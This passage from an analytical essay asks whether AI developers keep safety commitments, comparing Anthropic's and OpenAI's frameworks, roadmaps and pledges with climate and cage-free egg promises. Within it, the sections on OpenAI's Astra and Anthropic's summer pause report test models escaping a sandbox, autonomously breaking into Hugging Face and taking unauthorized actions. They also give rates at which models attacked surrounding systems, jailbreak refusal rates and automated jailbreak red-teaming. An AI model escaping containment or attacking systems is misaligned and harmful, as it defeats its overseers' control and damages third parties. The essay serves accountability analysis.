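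The fourth prediction, that developers make commitments conditional on what competitors do, holds at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence about their motives, because METR suggested a similar exception in 2023. But METR's version was stricter, since a developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including lobbying intensively for regulation. Anthropic's 2024 footnote required lobbying only once the company had lowered its safeguards, and OpenAI's exception doesn't require it at all.

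Companies under competitive pressure tend to loosen their pledges after their rivals do, but Anthropic acted on a situation that it said had not happened yet. That could be sensible preparation, but it also means the company could cite competition as its reason without showing that any particular competitor had behaved badly.

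## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

Outsiders can judge whether a company keeps a conditional commitment only after the condition is met. At Anthropic this happened in May 2025, when the company could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was below a weapons threshold, and again in November 2026, when it decided it had met its threshold for AI research. At OpenAI it happened in August 2026 with Astra. Each time, the company took precautions that were a burden to it, and also changed its rules shortly beforehand or promised to change them shortly afterwards.

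### Claude Opus 4 and the security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was well short of each capability threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed that threshold. The threshold at issue was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

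A model that crossed this threshold needed the ASL-3 protections. The deployment protections had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the security protections had to make it very difficult for non-state attackers to steal the model's weights. Anthropic also had to check that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4.

This rule put the burden of proof on the company, so Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections without evidence that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous.

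On 14 May, days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. According to Anthropic's log of changes, an amended footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to protect the model against, for example, a skilled engineer with access to the weights who copied them to sell to a criminal group.

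In the log, Anthropic called this "a minor revision," gave no reason for it, and referred readers to the changelog at the end of the policy. The change affected more than weapons, because the policy required the same security standard for a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop because they need access to do their jobs, and a standard that no company can meet is of little use. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 included several measures against insiders, such as an insider threat programme and a rule that more than one person approve access to the weights. The new footnote did not require Anthropic to drop any of them. The company also announced the change and published a marked-up copy.

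The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had revised the policy only six weeks earlier without changing this point. If it then found that its defences against insiders fell short, it could have used an existing provision that allowed interim measures to reduce the risk until the full protections were in place. The public would then have learned that the protections were incomplete. Outsiders still cannot tell whether Claude Opus 4 would have met the old standard.

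This was a small slip. Anthropic kept most of a demanding promise, including protections against misuse that took work from many teams, but narrowed part of the rest just before it was due.

### OpenAI's response to Astra

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had planned and carried out the attack autonomously. Astra was not one of these models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let the work resume in stages.

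On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had promised to halt development of Critical models, but it had not yet decided that Astra was one. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown that the framework required.

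OpenAI in fact paused several things, for different reasons:

| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules | Possible Critical ability | As each task met the rules, with many still waiting on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment and a more secure training environment | 28 August |
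| Some smaller experimental runs | The same higher standards | Still on hold on 1 September |

*Reinforcement learning* is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI first said it was slowing down because of both the incident and the doubts about Astra, but on 1 September it linked the two-week halt specifically to the incident. The pause in non-compliant work on Astra and the delay to its release can therefore be attributed to the framework more than the widely reported halt can.

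By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. In tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a web page let it run commands on the computer. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release. So OpenAI never formally considered Astra Critical while also considering its safeguards inadequate. The company had done most of the work on the safeguards during the 25 days when Astra's status was undecided, and it had restarted its largest training run four days before deciding.

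Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the designation to avoid a halt. It acted on a suspicion, which is better than waiting for proof, and a month is a short time to test a model and strengthen its safeguards. But if the safeguards had needed a year, OpenAI would have had to either leave Astra's status undecided for that year or declare it Critical and halt development.

OpenAI also decided for itself how much protection was enough, and it has not set a refusal rate that would count as sufficient under the framework. In tests where users tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied about one time in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and account monitoring.

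Another test, which OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident, measured whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the hard hacking task it was given. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

### What the Astra delay cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no figure for lost revenue or research time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might also stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. At first OpenAI offered the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers.

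Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the slowdown would last under commercial pressure. OpenAI announced it on 7 August and restarted the largest training run three weeks later. The company attributed the restart to the new safeguards, and outsiders could do little to check whether commercial pressure played a part. By mid-November OpenAI had released a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models.

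OpenAI wants its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. It gave no deadline, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the old text of its framework before changing it. In July, when it was already worried about its models' hacking abilities, it could have raised the Critical threshold or removed the promise to halt. A company that found a promise painful to keep might still loosen it before the next model arrives, so the new version will show whether OpenAI is willing to go through this again.

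### Anthropic's pause in the summer

Anthropic said on 19 August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a similar pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within two weeks, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too.

In Anthropic's incidents, the models were being tested without their normal cyber safeguards. In one case, an outside organisation had set up the test environment incorrectly, which gave the model internet access. Anthropic moved some teams to security work and let them return to their old jobs only when they had met security criteria. Fortune (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April.

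No model had reached a threshold that required this pause, so it doesn't count as a kept promise. The pause suggests that an alarming incident can make a company slow down whether or not it has a written commitment, so OpenAI's framework may not explain everything OpenAI did in the same weeks.

### Anthropic's research threshold

In November, Anthropic met its threshold for automating AI research, specifically its test of whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had edited this test in April and July 2026.

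In April, Anthropic said that readers had found the February wording unclear. They could have taken it to mean a doubling in researchers' productivity, whereas Anthropic meant a doubling in the overall progress of AI. The company described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. But the edit ruled out the reading that Anthropic's models would have met sooner. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so their productivity can double well before AI progress does.

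Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the test harder from 8 July, at about the time the company was approaching the threshold. The evaluator METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The company announced that it had crossed the line in an unusual place. Before selling shares to the public in November, it had to file a prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company's business and risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, compared three versions of one paragraph in it:

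| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The day before the last of these changes, Anthropic published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects. But the company did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become.

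Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed the RSP on the page where Anthropic records changes to it would have missed the most important finding the company had yet made under the policy. The finding may have appeared first in the prospectus because American securities law makes a company liable for misleading investors there.

### What the threshold used to require

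The version of the RSP that Anthropic used until February had a similar threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up growth in effective compute. The obligations attached to it were very different:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least enough to stop theft by states | Ambitious research projects, with protection against states recommended for the whole industry |
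| Risks from the model's own goals | Expected to require a case that Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels | Systematic assessments, described in risk reports |
| If the safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every relevant competitor has contained the risk |

The newer version contains some firm obligations. Williams and Freund note that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public roadmap. It also plans to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. But neither of the two conditions for a delay seems to apply. Anthropic cannot easily claim a clear lead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

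If Anthropic had kept the pause commitment it dropped in February, the 10 November finding would probably have triggered it, unless the company had invoked the exception. This fits the prediction that companies loosen their most burdensome promises before those promises take effect.

The same finding supports Karnofsky's argument that a promise to pause tempts a company to judge its models below the threshold. Anthropic, which would not have to pause, declared the threshold met based on a forecast rather than waiting for firmer data. A company that still faced a pause might have found reasons to wait. Anthropic gave an early warning, but the warning committed it to much less than it would have before.

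### The delays of 30 November

Twenty days after the finding, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation for advanced AI and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. Several of them involved waiting:

| Step | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying *pretraining*, the first large stage of training, for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on safety and security, in Anthropic's judgment |
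| Pausing general release of new frontier models | None stated | Better *misuse classifiers*, the filters that detect harmful use |
| Limiting employees' use of one frontier model | None stated | Not stated, but Anthropic was testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls |
| Waiting before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | The end of the 14 days |

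Press reports conflated some of these. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the release of a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which they apply to pretraining. The pause in releases has no end date. Amodei wrote only that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He also limited the pause to general release, so Anthropic could presumably still give a new model to selected partners.

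Amodei called these steps voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

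### How costly the delays were

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

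Anthropic's delay went further than its prospectus had suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October version that the company would not slow its development unless the whole industry did. He also found that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. A month later, Anthropic held back its own training without waiting for its rivals to slow down.

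Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the six-week delay as expensive. They may have thought it too short to matter, or taken the announcement as a sign that a strong new model was coming. By contrast, share prices tended to fall when companies announced credible climate targets.

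It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise, a problem that climate targets share. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that moving staff was itself a sacrifice, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its earlier training schedule.

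The effect of even a genuine delay depends on how fast the company is moving. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covered an independent analysis from early November that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. At double speed, a year with a complete six-week stop would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so its delay probably slowed progress less than a complete stop would have.

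The waiting period in Anthropic's own trial is also much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. He proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long, before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one.

### Chosen pauses and promised pauses

These delays are evidence against the most cynical version of the comparison with corporate pledges, because a company that cared only about winning would not have frozen its largest training run or moved senior leaders away from building models. Anthropic's earlier delay of Mythos, which lasted four months according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), is further evidence.

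These actions are weaker evidence of whether companies keep promises, because the companies had not promised most of them. In July Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" a step that it then took in November, and it can stop whenever it is satisfied. A rival wondering whether Anthropic will also slow down next year has learned something about its leaders' attitudes but has no commitment to hold them to.

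The delays were also much shorter than the pause Anthropic had once promised. Karnofsky thought that protecting models against theft by states might require a pause of years. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining for at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that they will accept delays of weeks or a few months. Neither has yet faced a delay long enough for rivals to overtake it, and Anthropic changed its policy to avoid one.

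Incidents make it hard to tell how much written rules influenced companies' decisions, even in the case of the November delay. Amodei denied that an incident caused the delay, but by then the company had been through months of incidents and public criticism.

Claude Opus 4 is still the clearest case of a written rule changing what a company did. The rule required the protections even though no incident had occurred and Anthropic had no proof of danger. However, Anthropic also narrowed the rule days before it applied. Astra comes closest to the opposite pattern, because OpenAI did not change its rules until after it had acted, although the Hugging Face incident might have led to much the same precautions even without them.

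Anthropic will have to decide in January whether it has made enough progress to resume pretraining. It has not published the level of security or alignment it wants to reach, so if training restarts on schedule, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the company met its standard.

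## AI companies' promises with fixed dates

AI developers have also made promises that are due immediately or on a set date. Outsiders can check these much as they check climate targets, and enough have come due to test the fifth prediction, that developers keep promises that are procedural or easy to keep.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the list of public safety goals that Anthropic has had to maintain since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals the company has completed or changed, keeps their original wording and target dates. Together with the current roadmap from Anthropic, it gives this record up to late November:

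| Goal | Set in 2026 | Original target date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | February | 1 April 2026 | Met, logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | February | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | February | 1 July 2026 | Met, with a document dated June |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | February | 1 October 2026 | Modified in July, partly met, dropped on 19 October |
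| Build a better internal method for finding jailbreaks | February | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | February | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Keep and monitor central records of AI development | February | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Complete most of a long list of security improvements | February | 1 July 2027 | Pending, with two areas added in October |
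| Plan a highly secure research environment | April | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | April | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Publish a proposal on embedded outside evaluators | October | 15 December 2026 | Pending |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development | October | 15 January 2027 | Pending |

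Six of these goals had target dates before December. Anthropic met four of them on time or at most a day late, postponed one, and dropped one that it had only partly met. Counting the goal it finished early would make its record look better than it is, because the other goals due on 1 January cannot yet have failed.

Anthropic postponed the plan for a secure research environment ten days before it was due. It wanted the same people to work on the long list of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety, and it had begun to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. In October it reported that it had built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but had not focused on physical security. The postponement looks like a choice between priorities. In July 2027, when the list is due, outsiders will get some evidence on whether it was a good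 choice.

The goal that Anthropic dropped concerned Claude's constitution, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic had promised to publish changes to it within 90 days of making them internally. In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new text, and called the edit a clarification. The edit also loosened the promise, since the company could now work with a revised constitution for months before the 90 days began.

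In October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal. It had kept the constitution public and reported regular tests of its models' behaviour. But it had tested those methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Stopping may have been an honest response to learning that the checks were redundant. But the checks may also have been weak, since they were designed to catch only inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect.

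The early success was in *red-teaming*, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and compared it with the outsiders the company pays to find them. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's filters for biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one to two days, whereas the human contests had taken weeks to months.

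This result is impressive but doesn't quite match the original goal of equaling the combined abilities of all the participants. A hundred weaker jailbreaks might together reveal more than the single best one. Anthropic judged its own findings more substantial overall and plans to publish a fuller account.

Anthropic grades all the goals this way. It also calls them non-binding and "subject to change", though it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't deliver. Mowshowitz called the February policy, including the roadmap, a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Some of the goals are also hard to fail. Anthropic can meet the one on the pace of AI development by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to. The data retention goal offered a similar choice, and in May Anthropic announced that it would not set a follow-up goal.

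In other ways the roadmap is better than most climate pledges. Anthropic keeps the old wording where readers can find it, so a goal can't disappear as Finnair's 2020 target did. The May version gives the same dates for the three pending February goals as the current one, which confirms that the company hasn't quietly moved them. Anthropic also said how confident it was in several of the goals when it set them. It was highly confident about the two due in April and moderately confident about the red-teaming, and it warned that its tests on misaligned models were not yet thorough enough. Such forecasts help outsiders judge whether a company that later changes a goal has really learned something.

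Unlike a trigger, a fixed date does not move up if the danger arrives early. In the roadmap, Anthropic expected to have achieved most of these goals by the time its models could dramatically accelerate AI research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. It told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had already met its threshold for automating AI research. The central monitoring was not due until January and the security improvements not until July, so Anthropic could finish both on time but after the danger they are meant to reduce has begun.

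### Frameworks due at the Paris summit

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened almost nine months later, on 10 February 2025. Several published theirs just in time. Wildeford, writing from Paris during the summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, assessed all sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework, because the assessment covered more than whether one existed.

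METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in its March 2025 survey. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve that December, although four more companies had by then joined the original sixteen. So companies that had not published a framework within a few weeks of the deadline generally still hadn't ten months later.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. Excluding these eight leaves 12 of the 20 companies, or 60%, about the same as the share of companies that met their 2020 climate targets. Mistral later came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

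Some of the twelve met the deadline with documents that committed them to little. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. The companies had promised to show how they would manage severe risks, and publishing a document with such conditions does not by itself keep that promise.

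The pledge also allowed companies to revise their approach, but committed them to publishing updates that included their reasons (text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Zhu found no published account of any of xAI's four revisions, so xAI appears to have broken this part of the pledge each time.

xAI was also late with its final text. It had a draft ready for the Paris summit and set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for the finished version, which it missed, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still urging the company to improve its draft. That month xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that is standard in the industry, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s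 Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI published its final framework in August, six months after the summit and without the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI wrote that a coding model's result on the MASK dishonesty benchmark was no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, but the framework's 50% limit had no such exception.

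The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with including numerical thresholds in its framework, but noted that the framework did not specify what the company would do if a model breached one. On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a new version and said it complied with California's law.

OpenAI had published its first framework well before the pledge. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris summit, OpenAI said it planned to publish a revised Preparedness Framework later in 2025, and it did so in April.

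### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made its most expensive dated promise earlier, in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than any human. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Safety researchers compete with product teams for this computing power.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. They said OpenAI's leaders had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In May 2024, less than a year after the promise, both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond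 to Kahn's request for comment.

In April 2026, Tech Brew reported that *The New Yorker* had found the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That figure is hard to compare with the promise, because the promised 20% was a fixed amount, based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and its total later grew to 1,000, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the new total. Kahn's sources avoid this problem by comparing what the team received with the amount secured as of July 2023.

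The wording allowed OpenAI to delay. One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained to the team how it would count the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second reading, most of the compute is not due until the year ending in July 2027, and OpenAI could still keep the promise by giving the compute to other safety researchers. But the promise had slipped by May 2024, because OpenAI had disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute. If OpenAI never reports how much it spent on this work, the promise will also become a disappeared target.

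Kahn's sources partly blame the loss of Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader. He was a co-founder of OpenAI and the only member of the team with enough influence to win the argument over chips. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever did no further work at the company. Most of the sources said the shortage of chips got worse after that, though one said it had existed from the beginning. Climate pledges can also suffer when the executive who championed them leaves, but this team lost its champion within five months of the announcement.

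### The White House commitments

The commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies had no deadline, because the companies agreed to start on them immediately. They promised to keep following them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on 30 indicators, with wording taken directly from the commitments. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest by discussion. The published version of the study puts the average at 52%, one percentage point lower than the earlier version, with OpenAI still highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

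Some of the other results fit the idea that companies keep promises that suit them. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them had nothing to mark because they make no models that produce either. The results for outside reporting of flaws fit less well. Eight companies scored zero and the average was 34%, even though paying outsiders to report flaws is fairly cheap for a large company and the company has a reason to publicise the offer.

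These scores measure public disclosure, so they can make a company's conduct look worse or better than it is. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, so a company with excellent security could still score zero on security.

A company could also score well while acting badly, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for positive steps even if other behaviour contradicted them. OpenAI received credit for advancing AI safety research based on evidence through the end of 2024, the year it disbanded its Superalignment team. It may have deserved that credit, since it continued to publish safety research, but the score did not reflect what the team had been refused. OpenAI did not get credit for empowering its trust and safety teams.

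Google scored 77%, the third-highest result. A few months after the period the study covers, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report, although publishing one is among the easier promises for a developer to keep. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits.

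The study also has no baseline, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that was already testing its models for dangerous abilities in 2023 would have earned the same points without signing anything.

### Cheap promises and short deadlines

The fifth prediction holds fairly well for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic delivered on time or within a day of the deadline when a goal required only a report, a choice of projects or a set of proposals. Its record was more mixed when a goal required research or engineering. OpenAI revised its framework as planned but apparently gave its safety team only a small part of the promised compute.

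The prediction is less accurate for other promises. Writing a framework takes less work than securing a model against spies, yet 8 of the 20 companies that had promised one had not published it by the end of 2025. xAI missed its own deadline by three months, though it had already drafted the document. Google, which has far more resources, did not have a routine report ready on time.

The incentive model can explain this, though only after the fact. Under that model, a company keeps a promise only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Breaking a promise may hardly hurt a company that few people are watching, so even an easy promise can lapse. That would explain the smaller signatories but not Google. The prediction should have been that developers keep easy promises when somebody is likely to check.

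There are too few cases to say whether companies keep short deadlines more often than long ones. Of the six roadmap goals due before December, Anthropic met two of the three it had given itself about six weeks to complete, and two of the three it had given itself four to eight months to complete. The Seoul pledge allowed almost nine months, and 60% of the companies published a safety framework.

OpenAI's compute promise is the only one here that ran for several years, and it slipped. It was also by far the most expensive, so its length may not have been the cause. The trouble began in the first year, before circumstances had much time to change, so the distant end date probably mattered more because it let OpenAI put off the spending without clearly breaking its word than because it left time for circumstances to change.

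Four more of Anthropic's roadmap goals are due by 15 January 2027. Two are policy documents, which should be easy to deliver. The other two, both due on 1 January, are to automate its investigations of attacks and to monitor all its critical AI development. These will take much more work, so they will be a better test of whether Anthropic meets difficult goals on time.

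## Whether campaigns, laws and outside reviewers keep promises in force

In the model of a single pledge, a company delivers only if breaking the promise and rewriting it would both be worse for the company than keeping it. Campaigners can punish a company as harshly for rewriting a pledge as for breaking it, but most laws penalize only the breach. Outside reviewers usually cannot punish a company, but they can make a breach harder to hide.

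### Campaigns over cage-free eggs

From about 2015, animal welfare groups persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, mostly by 2025. The groups usually approached a company privately first. If it refused, they protested at its premises and attacked its brand in public until it published a pledge with a deadline.

Campaigners kept up the pressure after companies made their pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition founded by The Humane League, asks companies for progress figures, publishes the results and campaigns against companies that fall behind. A company that quietly moved its deadline from 2025 to 2030 could expect much the same treatment as one that missed it. By the alliance's counts, companies had fulfilled roughly nine in ten of the pledges due by 2024. By comparison, 61% of climate targets due in 2020 were met.

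Part of that gap comes from the nature of the promise, since farmers already know how to keep hens without cages, the extra cost per egg is small, and several American states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. The count also gives a small hotel group the same weight as Walmart, which warned before its 2025 deadline that it would probably miss it. Kroger, another large American grocer, replaced its promise of 100% by 2025 with about 70% by 2030. In early 2025 about 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages, according to the US Department of Agriculture, well below what the retailers' pledges required.

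The figures also depend on what companies choose to report, since campaigners rarely inspect the supply chain. Averages that cover only reporting companies are especially doubtful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 companies report and have switched 80% of their eggs on average, while the other 30 have switched 30%. The published average would be 80%, but the true average would be 65%. Campaigners do at least question companies that don't report, whereas no news outlet covered any of the climate targets that disappeared in 2020.

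### Groups that watch AI companies

The nearest equivalent in AI is the AI Policy Watchtower, run by The Midas Project, the nonprofit that graded companies on the Seoul pledge. It logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Zhu notes that it does not measure how common such edits are, or whether edits that weaken a policy are more likely to go unannounced.

A log like this makes an unannounced change easier to notice, but it gives outsiders no way to penalize the company for it. Egg campaigners can ask every company what share of its eggs is cage-free, and can threaten a restaurant chain's sales if the share is low. People who monitor AI frameworks have no comparable number to ask for, and most of a developer's customers have never read its framework.

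Campaigners can more easily hold a company to a promise that has a date and an enforcer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, grades OpenAI against its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which allowed it to restructure as a for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation. The foundation had a year to appoint another director who was not also on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks early. The site argues that OpenAI met the minimum but missed the intent, because only two of the foundation's eleven directors are not on the company's board. Still, OpenAI kept the promise on time, and it could not have changed the deadline on its own.

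### Laws on climate claims

Few laws require a company to keep a voluntary climate pledge, but many forbid it to mislead customers about one. In 2024 New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS over its claim that it would reach net zero by 2040, arguing that the company had no viable plan. In a settlement the following year, JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million and to present net zero as a goal rather than a pledge, which made its claim more accurate but its commitment weaker.

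Companies can also avoid the risk by saying less, which campaigners call *greenhushing*. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. In 2024, when Canada tightened its law on unsupported environmental claims, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, removed nearly everything from its website. A company loses little by dropping a target it never advertised, so a law that leads companies to say less may leave fewer pledges to enforce.

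A 2024 EU directive tries to avoid this. Under its rules, due to apply from September 2026, a company can advertise future performance only if it has published a realistic plan with measurable, dated targets and an independent expert regularly checks its progress. A company with such a plan can advertise its target with less legal risk.

Legislators revise deadlines too. The EU's sustainability reporting directive would have covered about 50,000 companies. In April 2025 the EU postponed it by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting. That December, negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. They also agreed to remove a related law's requirement that companies adopt climate transition plans. They wanted to reduce costs and help European companies compete, the same reasons companies give for loosening pledges. A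 legal deadline is harder to change than a corporate one because a parliament has to vote in public. But a company that expects the law to be relaxed can reasonably put off preparing for it.

### California's law and the European code

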